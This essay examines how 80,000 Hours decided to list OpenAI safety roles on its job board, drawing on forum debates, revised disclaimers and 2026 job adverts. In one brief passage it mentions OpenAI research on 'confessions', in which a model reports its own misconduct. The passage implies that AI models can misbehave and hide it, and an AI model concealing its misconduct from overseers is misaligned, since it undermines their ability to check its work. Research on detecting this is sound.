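On LessWrong, Elizabeth asked how 80,000 Hours tells a real safety role from a safety-washed one. She understood Barnes's answer to mean that it trusted OpenAI's word, and she called that trust "completely unjustified". When another commenter asked how likely it was that a role OpenAI called a safety role was genuine, she put the chance at about zero. She defined a genuine safety role as one in which any qualified person would advance safety faster than capabilities.

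Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, defended the role in the Raemon thread. He said he would be shocked if OpenAI pushed people who took that job into capabilities research they didn't want to do. He pointed to two recent OpenAI papers as obvious attempts at safety research, one on finding interpretable features inside a model and the other on helping people supervise models whose work is hard to check. He also said that most people who had joined to do that sort of research had not been moved to product or capabilities work against their will.

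Another commenter had heard that OpenAI staff were under a lot of pressure to make their safety work useful for products. The commenter wouldn't be surprised if someone ended up working on better censorship of the model's answers, which would make OpenAI money without reducing the risks people in the thread worried about. Shlegeris thought a different team did most of that work, although he didn't know where OpenAI had moved the Superalignment researchers.

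When Raemon saw OpenAI list a safety role, he was about 55% confident that it had much to do with preventing an existential catastrophe, and perhaps 25% confident that it did more existential good than harm. If only real safety roles can do net good, then by his figures a real safety role would have a slightly less than even chance of doing so. Shlegeris thought 55% was too low for a role whose description was plainly about existential safety. Like Barnes, he thought the team description made the purpose of the Alignment Science job clear.

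Much of this disagreement came from differing definitions. Shlegeris defined safety research by its subject, and argued that a job developing and publishing methods to reduce extinction risk counts even if the employer never adopts them. Elizabeth focused on the effect of hiring any qualified person. When the other commenter relaxed her standard to 90% of people who had the skills and took the risk seriously, she still gave a probability of zero, explaining that she didn't think any position anywhere met it. Her standard therefore can't show what is wrong with OpenAI's roles in particular.

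She later accepted that Shlegeris had shown she was confusing useful theoretical research with making OpenAI's own products safer. She now thought the company might well pay for research that helped others, but saw less than a 5% chance that it would slow production by a fifth or more to reduce AI risk.

Her account of how a real safety job goes wrong is more persuasive than her probability estimate. She doubted OpenAI would tell a committed safety researcher to switch to capabilities, but a manager could propose a series of borderline projects. The researcher, particularly an entry-level engineer, would find it hard to keep refusing. They would soon be asking whether a project could possibly help safety instead of how much it was likely to help. Neither the advert nor the team description would reveal this change, and the researcher might not notice it.

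Barnes explained his standard more fully in a later EA Forum exchange with Miller, who had complained of seeing dozens of jobs at AI companies on the board, including some in capabilities, lobbying and "propaganda". Barnes replied that the policy was not to post capabilities roles at frontier AI companies, and asked which listings Miller meant. He also said the board wouldn't list a job that someone would have to do badly to do good. He said it might list a job that the average recruit would do harmfully if the board's users would do it well because they knew more about the risks, but he couldn't immediately think of an example.

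Miller didn't name any roles. He argued that nobody can reliably align a superintelligence over the long term, so all safety research at companies trying to build one is safety-washing. If he is right, better screening by the job board won't help.

### The three teams in 2026

In October 2024, a LessWrong user asked what more OpenAI would have to do before 80,000 Hours stopped advertising its jobs. The user had read both discussions of Raemon's post without finding an answer, and called the question sarcastic but genuine.

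Barnes's July comments imply that 80,000 Hours would probably drop every OpenAI role only if all the safety teams failed his two tests and its staff also changed their minds about the value of protecting the models. The tests apply to individual teams, so even a serious scandal elsewhere in the company need not affect listings for a team that keeps publishing. Barnes already assumes that OpenAI is reckless when he argues for listing infosec roles, so further evidence of recklessness can't defeat that argument.

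Alignment Science still existed in 2026, and by then there was some evidence that it met Barnes's first test. OpenAI's 2026 advert *Researcher, Alignment Science* cites the team's recent research on "confessions", in which a model reports its own misconduct, and lists producing publishable results as part of the team's work. The research fits the 2024 description fairly well, because honest reports from a model would be valuable once people could no longer check its work directly.

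The result of the second test is less clear. In 2024 OpenAI defined the team's purpose around the problem of systems that people can't directly supervise. The 2026 description begins with training models "to understand what users are actually asking for" and to act on it within safety constraints, followed by verification and honesty. The team also puts promising techniques into the models OpenAI deploys. A model that understands its users is safer in some ways, but also a better product. That doesn't make the research fake, but Raemon could fairly cite the new wording as support for his suspicion about how OpenAI uses the word "alignment".

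OpenAI also has a wider Alignment team. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment* describes the work as making systems follow human intent, even in adversarial or high-stakes situations, and focusing on "risks that we can quantify". This focus makes progress easier to check, but it could steer researchers away from the dangers that most worry 80,000 Hours, which are hard to quantify before they happen.

Preparedness passes the second test more easily. According to OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, the team measures the growing capabilities of frontier models and keeps safeguards against misuse and misalignment on track for "extreme threats". Altman described broader concerns when he advertised for a new head of preparedness. Gizmodo reported that he mentioned the models' effects on mental health and their ability to find security vulnerabilities. Both are real harms, but the mental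 health effects are fairly different from the catastrophic risks that made Barnes want people on the team.

OpenAI filed the Frontier Risk Mitigations advert under Safety Systems, the group Barnes had trusted least. The group now does a mixture of safety and product work, as Barnes expected. *Researcher, Robustness & Safety Training* describes the group's broad job as making sure OpenAI's best models can be deployed safely. *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* concerns AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The Agent Safety team tries to make severe accidents less likely while keeping the agents effective, and it turns real failures into training material.

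But Safety Systems has also been building a team for misalignment research. According to OpenAI's listing for *Researcher, Misalignment Research*, that team's task is to identify and understand the risks of misaligned AGI "far in advance of when they can pose harm". On paper, this is closer to the original idea of superalignment than the current description of Alignment Science is. Judging Safety Systems as a single team would therefore group some of OpenAI's most relevant safety research with its routine deployment work.

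OpenAI wrote these adverts, so they are good evidence of what it tells applicants but much weaker evidence of how employees spend their time. For Preparedness and Safety Systems, the adverts are relevant only to the second of Barnes's tests, because a team can have an excellent mandate without publishing anything.

### OpenAI roles on the boards in 2026

In March 2026 the 80,000 Hours board listed 30 open roles at OpenAI. By November, according to 80,000 Hours, it listed 28, the same number as at Google DeepMind, and 39 at Anthropic. For all three companies, the board listed only roles in AI safety, policy and security. The totals depend heavily on how many people each company is trying to hire, so similar totals don't show that 80,000 Hours staff think equally well of the companies.

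The restriction is a little wider than the one Barnes described in July 2024, when he mentioned only infosec and direct safety work. Policy jobs are harder to classify than either. Hilton had guessed in his review that many of the top labs would lobby for measures that reduce existential risk, and that they lacked the staff to work out what to ask for. Remmelt expected them to lobby as other technology companies do, to open markets and avoid restrictive regulations. A policy employee could do a lot of good if Hilton was right and a lot of harm if Remmelt was, possibly under the same job title.

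The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit that supports the EA movement, also listed OpenAI roles. In June 2026 it advertised a *Researcher, Alignment Science* job with a base salary of $250,000 to $445,000 plus equity. Raemon had disputed a job with the same title two years earlier. The board gave direct impact and career capital as routes to doing good, the same two reasons 80,000 Hours uses.

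Another June listing, the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Product Manager, Cyber Safety*, was for someone to set product plans and build safety into how OpenAI developed and deployed its models. The role was much more clearly connected to safety than the product manager's job at Anthropic that Remmelt had complained about in 2023, but it was also on the boundary between safety and product work that had worried Barnes.

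By November the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board listed more OpenAI jobs, in interpretability and in the risks of AI systems that improve themselves. According to its *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety* page, most of the board's opportunities came from 80,000 Hours and Probably Good, another careers adviser. So an OpenAI vacancy that also appears on 80,000 Hours' own board may reflect only one decision to list it.

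## Whether a listing is an endorsement, and how the warnings changed

Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* labels OpenAI's recursive self-improvement job "Direct high impact on an important cause". The label describes the job, but a reader could easily take it as approval of the employer too. Barnes wanted to separate the two, telling Raemon that 80,000 Hours doesn't "conceptualize the board as endorsing organisations" and that he sometimes disagrees with the mission of an organisation whose roles he lists.

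Several commenters replied that readers don't make this distinction. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher long active in EA, argued that people know 80,000 Hours for helping them do good with their careers, so many will take a listing as approval of the employer. He thought disclaimers would help only a little, because 80,000 Hours does more or less endorse many of the other organisations listed. A commenter called calebp, who broadly supported Barnes's policy, worried that people would assume the recommendation partly extended to other jobs at OpenAI. He thought that was a reasonable assumption about most employers on the board but wrong about OpenAI.

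The board's slogan made the misunderstanding more likely. In late July 2024 Remmelt pointed out that the top of the page still described the jobs as "Handpicked to help you tackle the world's most pressing problems with your ..." Kaufman saw no contradiction in endorsing a role at a harmful company, and logically there isn't one. But a casual reader of the slogan would have no reason to suspect that 80,000 Hours distrusts some of the employers.

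Raemon was less certain about endorsement than about delisting. He thought pressuring people to avoid statements that others might read as endorsements did more harm than good. He still wanted 80,000 Hours to count the implied approval as a drawback, and thought the organization was mixing honest recommendations with corporate diplomacy. Barnes accepted that implied endorsement could be a problem and said he would think about how to reduce it.

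The same argument came up about the 80,000 Hours podcast. One commenter wanted it to stop interviewing OpenAI employees because an appearance makes the employer look good, while calebp thought listeners took an interview only as a sign that the guest was interesting. Rebecca was more worried that company publicity teams could easily shape the interviews. She said that 80,000 Hours sent guests the questions in advance and let them remove answers afterwards.

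### Cale's poll

Cotton-Barratt said he would be surprised if a survey found that fewer than 10% of the board's users saw a listing as a kind of endorsement, and that such a result would make him view the current approach more favorably. Nobody seems to have run that survey. The closest thing is a Twitter poll that Yonatan Cale, an EA Forum writer, ran no later than September 2023.

Cale told EA Twitter users that the board was not "a list of impactful jobs", that it also included jobs meant to build career capital, and that they had no way to tell which were which. He polled them on whether they had known this and whether it was important. Of 140 voters, 55% hadn't known and thought it was important, and the other three answers got about 15% each. If the four answers were the four combinations of yes and no, about 70% hadn't known.

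This is weak evidence about endorsement. The voters chose to take part, and Cale told them there was a problem before asking whether they had noticed it. Twitter users who follow EA aren't a good sample of the board's readers, though newcomers might well have been even more confused. Most importantly, Cale asked about career capital. Someone could know that the board lists jobs for career capital and still believe that 80,000 Hours approves of every employer on it.

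Staff had told Cale that they couldn't feasibly label each role as one or the other, because every role offered some of both. Instead, they planned to mark the organisations on their "top recommended list". This plan suggests that 80,000 Hours had a view on which organisations were good, as Cotton-Barratt later argued. On 11 September 2023 Cale added a note that changes to the board had mostly resolved his criticism.

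Cale returned to the subject in July 2024, writing in Raemon's thread that the disclaimers had always been there but that he and others had still treated the board as a direct path to impact. He advised 80,000 Hours to stop trying to change its reputation with disclaimers and to list the high-impact jobs people expected. Rebecca asked how this applied to OpenAI, since Barnes was recommending the alignment roles for their impact. Cale agreed that his complaint didn't cover those roles if Barnes thought they were high-impact.

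In another reply to Cale, Barnes said the board tagged skill-building roles "Career development" and explained the category in a menu and the FAQ, so he saw little risk of misunderstanding. On 20 August 2026 Cale updated his post again to say he had looked at the board and thought it was "misleading again", but he didn't explain what had changed.

### Two sections, or harsher ratings

Cotton-Barratt proposed splitting the board into an endorsed section and a general one. The endorsed section would contain only roles at organisations that 80,000 Hours was happy to vouch for, where a new employee could do good simply by helping the organisation succeed. The general section would contain every role that might be valuable, as the board already did. If 80,000 Hours wanted only the general list, he thought it should rename the list and move it to another website, because otherwise it was using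 up its own reputation to support the employers.

Kaufman proposed splitting the listings by how much a job depends on the right person taking it, while Cotton-Barratt proposed splitting them by employer. Under Cotton-Barratt's split, an OpenAI security job would go in the general section even if almost anyone qualified could do good in it. He would have kept the endorsed section small and used the FAQ to explain that leaving an organisation out was not a criticism. But readers who ignore the small print now would probably ignore that explanation too, and a good organisation that staff didn't know well could look as suspect as OpenAI.

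Habryka liked the idea of separate sections, but he didn't want 80,000 Hours to simplify its advice for casual readers. He thought it should recommend the best jobs according to its full judgment and be willing to say harsh things about the employers. That might mean warning applicants that a workplace could be miserable, or that they could cause substantial harm there if they weren't careful. He wanted a separate judgment on each organisation, which a general warning in a career guide couldn't provide.

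Cotton-Barratt worried that if 80,000 Hours told people to treat OpenAI as a hostile environment, OpenAI might treat 80,000 Hours as hostile, and applicants might have to hide where they got their advice. Habryka answered that 80,000 Hours should give its honest opinion and accept any retaliation, and shouldn't send people into companies as secret agents. He thought that leaving out crucial facts to protect OpenAI's reputation would mean giving in to a threat.

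Habryka also cited the example of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the FTX cryptocurrency exchange and a major EA donor. Many people had trusted what the EA community said about him. FTX collapsed in 2022, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Habryka thought this trust had caused enormous harm. He argued that the community, and 80,000 Hours in particular, acts as a rating agency, and that a rating agency fails at its main job if it can't publish bad ratings. Cotton-Barratt largely agreed with the comparison but still favoured some courtesy in public, because readers tend to assume that a blunt critic means something even worse, and small disputes can grow into large ones.

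A rating agency also has to be independent. 80,000 Hours discloses in a note to its career review that Holden Karnofsky, who wrote an article the review links to, cofounded its largest funder, Coefficient Giving. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, who owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Nobody in the thread suggested that this affected the OpenAI listings, but a ratings service for AI employers would have to deal with such ties.

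Cotton-Barratt and Habryka then each drafted a warning. Cotton-Barratt's first draft credited OpenAI with a repeated interest in safety and several safety teams. It also covered the concerns of departing staff, the resources promised to safety teams, and the pressure on leavers to sign nondisparagement agreements. Habryka found this "somewhat too Orwellian", by which he meant vague in order to seem friendly. His own version held OpenAI responsible for substantial harm and compared working there to joining "a large tobacco company, hoping to reduce the harm". It still credited OpenAI for its safety teams, but it added that many former staff found the leadership untrustworthy, and it advised against every job outside safety and computer security. He admitted it was a bit too "edgy" and needed more work.

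Cotton-Barratt could not endorse the opening paragraph, so he rewrote it to say that many thoughtful people wanted to pause AI development and others wanted to speed it up in the US. He wrote that both groups were probably mistaken, although slowing down everywhere would probably be good, and that it was therefore "not obviously good to help OpenAI with its mission". He kept the tobacco comparison but wrote that it "may be more appropriate". Habryka disagreed with the new paragraph but called it a defensible position.

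Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, noted that the rewrite would apply equally to Anthropic. Cotton-Barratt explained that he was replacing only Habryka's first paragraph and would keep the specific complaints about OpenAI. Those complaints are more useful to an applicant choosing between companies, because the broken promises and exit contracts were on record and particular to OpenAI, while the tobacco comparison depends on a disputed view of the whole industry.

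Other people suggested changing the layout. Lucie Philippon proposed removing OpenAI's logo and replacing its name with something like "Harmful frontier AI Lab". calebp thought this was too adversarial, and Raemon didn't support it either. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Raemon's post suggested that readers should have to open a list of concerns, with links, before they could reach the application button, but later preferred a full page of details on the 80,000 Hours site.

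Elizabeth thought no disclaimer could work because the job would still be on the board. She argued that a warning could even make the job more attractive, because readers would wonder why 80,000 Hours would host something so dangerous unless it was important. A warning that the work is risky but important might well attract an ambitious applicant like her hesitant Bob, but a note about threats to employees' pay seems much less likely to attract anyone. 80,000 Hours could test her claim by comparing clicks on OpenAI jobs before and after it changed the warning, but it hasn't published such a comparison.

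### The changing description of OpenAI

80,000 Hours changed the warning twice within five weeks of Raemon's post. The board shows a short description of each employer beside its vacancies, and on 4 July 2024 the commenter peterbarnett copied OpenAI's into Raemon's thread. In it, 80,000 Hours called OpenAI "a leading AI research and product company", mentioned its alignment, policy and security teams, and linked to the career review for "considerations" about working there. The only hint of a problem was a sentence saying that OpenAI was "currently the subject of news stories relating to their safety work".

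peterbarnett pointed out that a reader who hadn't followed the departures could take that sentence as good news. He proposed saying that 80,000 Hours recommended these specific positions because they might be high impact, and would not necessarily recommend other jobs at OpenAI, "especially jobs which increase AI capabilities". Barnes agreed that the text needed to be more concrete. He said he had put it up "while 'everything was happening'" and that neglecting to change it afterward was his mistake.

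On 5 July he replaced it with a description that closely followed peterbarnett's suggestion, recommending specific positions but not necessarily others, as calebp had also asked. The new text left out the remark about capabilities. It was clearer about what 80,000 Hours was recommending, but without the sentence about news stories, it no longer contained any hint that something had gone wrong at OpenAI.

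Raemon called this "pretty insufficient" but an improvement. The day before, he had predicted that 80,000 Hours would keep the adverts and adjust the disclaimer just enough to give itself some deniability. He thought an accurate advert would say that OpenAI had not kept its safety promises and that people had left because they felt ineffective, though he admitted this would make a very strange job advert. He now offered a milder draft that he thought Barnes might accept. In it, he described OpenAI as a "frontier" company, a word he thought gave it less status than "leading", and asked applicants to judge for themselves whether a role did more good than harm.

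Barnes announced the next version on 8 August. It used "frontier" and some of Raemon's other wording, but left out his request that applicants make their own judgment. 80,000 Hours changed "recommend" to "post" when describing what it did with specific opportunities, and changed "considerations" to "concerns about doing harm". Barnes made the second change for Anthropic and Google DeepMind too. For OpenAI alone, he added that there had been "concerns around OpenAI's HR practices", with a link to a Washington Post article. Elizabeth had complained a month earlier that the board listed OpenAI without mentioning how the company had treated its employees' pay.

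Barnes explained that 80,000 Hours kept getting bad news about OpenAI. He wasn't sure whether the company had really cancelled the nondisparagement agreements, but thought applicants should know there was something to look into. He kept the text short so people would read it, and credited internal discussions and some of the comments.

Raemon agreed that this was an improvement. Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, called it a great update but thought Barnes had linked to the wrong article. The Washington Post report was about clauses that stopped employees talking to regulators, and Nanda preferred Kelsey Piper's report on the threats to employees' equity. He was asking what he would warn a friend about, and his first concern was a threat to take away millions of dollars of stock the friend had already earned. Raemon thought both were bad enough to matter on an EA job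 board, and Nanda was happy to include both if there was room. Nanda's test is a good one for a notice aimed at applicants, and the term "HR practices" understates what he was describing.

By March 2026 the description was much blunter. 80,000 Hours wrote that it had concerns about OpenAI's record on safety and responsible development and did "not recommend almost any roles at OAI". It said it still listed some because OpenAI might create AGI within the next decade, in which case safety and security work there could be extremely important.

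This is close to the advice in Habryka's draft but leaves out the tobacco company. It also goes further than calebp had asked in 2024. But 80,000 Hours had removed the sentence about HR practices, so applicants would have to follow the link to the career review to learn about the exit contracts. It had also returned to the word "recommend", writing that it was confident in recommending only safety and security roles. The heading above the vacancies covered policy roles as well, which leaves it unclear how strongly 80,000 Hours supported those.

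The date of the new wording is also unclear. The page links to models that OpenAI released in April 2025, so staff edited some part of it after that, but they could have rewritten the warning at any time in the nineteen months after August 2024.

### Missing stairs and a threatened boycott

Many of the complaints in July 2024 were about what applicants could learn from the board. On 11 July Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #72*, an issue of his AI newsletter, that 80,000 Hours listed OpenAI jobs with no warnings about the company's safety record, its broken promises or its treatment of employees. He called this "a severe missing stair problem", meaning a hazard that regulars know to avoid but newcomers don't. In its 5 July description, 80,000 Hours had already cautioned readers about other OpenAI jobs, but it hadn't covered any of the three subjects he named, so his criticism was fair. The August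 version partly answered his criticism, but it still didn't mention the promised computing power.

In the comments on Raemon's LessWrong post, one person answered a similar complaint by saying that few people with a decent chance of getting a safety research job at OpenAI could be unaware of what had happened there. Another commenter thought some applicants would know there had been drama but not know the details. That seems likely, and a short warning with good links would help them.

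Linda Linsefors, who builds AI safety communities, wrote in the same thread that she was considering a boycott. She would stop linking to 80,000 Hours and tell people not to trust its advice until it at least put warning labels on the board, and she would urge other community builders to do the same. She first wrote that OpenAI's whole safety team had quit, then corrected the claim but kept her demand.

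One commenter accepted her right to boycott but regretted the escalation because it might push 80,000 Hours to defend its image instead of discussing the problem. The same commenter also felt that the community had been far too warm towards OpenAI. Another suggested that she predict her own behaviour instead of issuing a demand, for example by saying she would probably hesitate to recommend 80,000 Hours if nothing changed. A third argued that the strength of an objection should depend on how bad the conduct was, not on how easily the organisation could respond.

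Linsefors asked why the people who preferred gentler wording hadn't raised the issue themselves. She said she had already told 80,000 Hours that many people would take a listing as an endorsement, and had given up on being heard. She also thought EA was growing so fast that most members at any time were new and didn't know about the organisation's past mistakes.

On 24 July, she wrote on the EA Forum that she couldn't find the disclaimer, almost three weeks after Barnes had changed the description. She was looking for it and knew it was supposed to exist, so an ordinary applicant could easily have missed it. There is no sign that the boycott went ahead or that it influenced the August wording. Despite the warnings, the LessWrong question *What should OpenAI do that it hasn't already done* still described 80,000 Hours in October as "(implicitly)" endorsing OpenAI.

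In Raemon's thread, peterbarnett had complained that the career review's list of pros and cons "sort of buries" the risk of helping to build extremely dangerous AI, and wanted that risk at the top of the cons. Shah replied that it was already second on that list. If peterbarnett meant that the risk should settle the question, Shah said, then 80,000 Hours and many others, including Shah, disagreed, and peterbarnett should try to persuade them with arguments rather than "applying political pressure". Habryka thought the thread was a fine place for people to state their opinions as stakeholders. He didn't know how to begin arguing the substance with 80,000 Hours staff, so he would state his view first and let them respond with arguments.

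### The rewritten career review

In August 2024, 80,000 Hours published a substantially rewritten review that put the risk of contributing to systems that could cause extreme harm first among the cons, as peterbarnett had wanted. 80,000 Hours thanks Shah, among others, for feedback. It had decided on the rewrite in May, before the forum dispute, because the events of the previous year had made it more concerned about these companies.

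Its overall recommendation is "it's complicated". 80,000 Hours still thinks a job at a frontier AI company is the best option for some readers, mainly in safety research, some governance work, policies for releasing models safely, and information security. It believes most other jobs there mainly help the company succeed and speed up progress towards very powerful AI. So it advises readers to avoid research and engineering aimed at making models more powerful, as well as business, product, marketing, design, communications, fundraising, HR, sales and operations. It notes that there are exceptions, such as an operations job that helps a safety team work with the rest of the company.

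The advice has a broad exception that lets readers take one of these jobs if they trust the company's leadership and structures enough to "feel awesome about them being a force for good". 80,000 Hours also kept Hilton's career capital argument, though it now adds warnings about conflicts of interest and about pay that makes it hard to leave.

Among the companies that publicly prioritise safety, the review criticises OpenAI in particular. It describes Altman's removal and return, and argues that his apparent willingness to take OpenAI's staff to Microsoft casts doubt on whether the company would reliably put safety first. Microsoft would not have been bound by the OpenAI nonprofit's mission to benefit all of humanity. The review also covers the Superalignment resignations and the missing computing power, which 80,000 Hours takes as a sign that OpenAI was investing less in safety than its public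 statements implied. 80,000 Hours staff later added an account of OpenAI's legal struggle, from 2024 into 2025, to end the nonprofit's direct control of the business.

The nondisparagement agreements appear in a different part of the review as an example of how a job can restrict what someone does after leaving. OpenAI has ended the practice, but 80,000 Hours warns that a company could still put pressure on former employees.

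None of this tells readers to avoid OpenAI. The review also cites AI Lab Watch, a site that scores companies on their safety practices, which at the time ranked OpenAI second to Anthropic and ahead of Google DeepMind. The review leaves readers to decide how far to trust each company, while 80,000 Hours gives its own view on trusting OpenAI in the March 2026 job board description.
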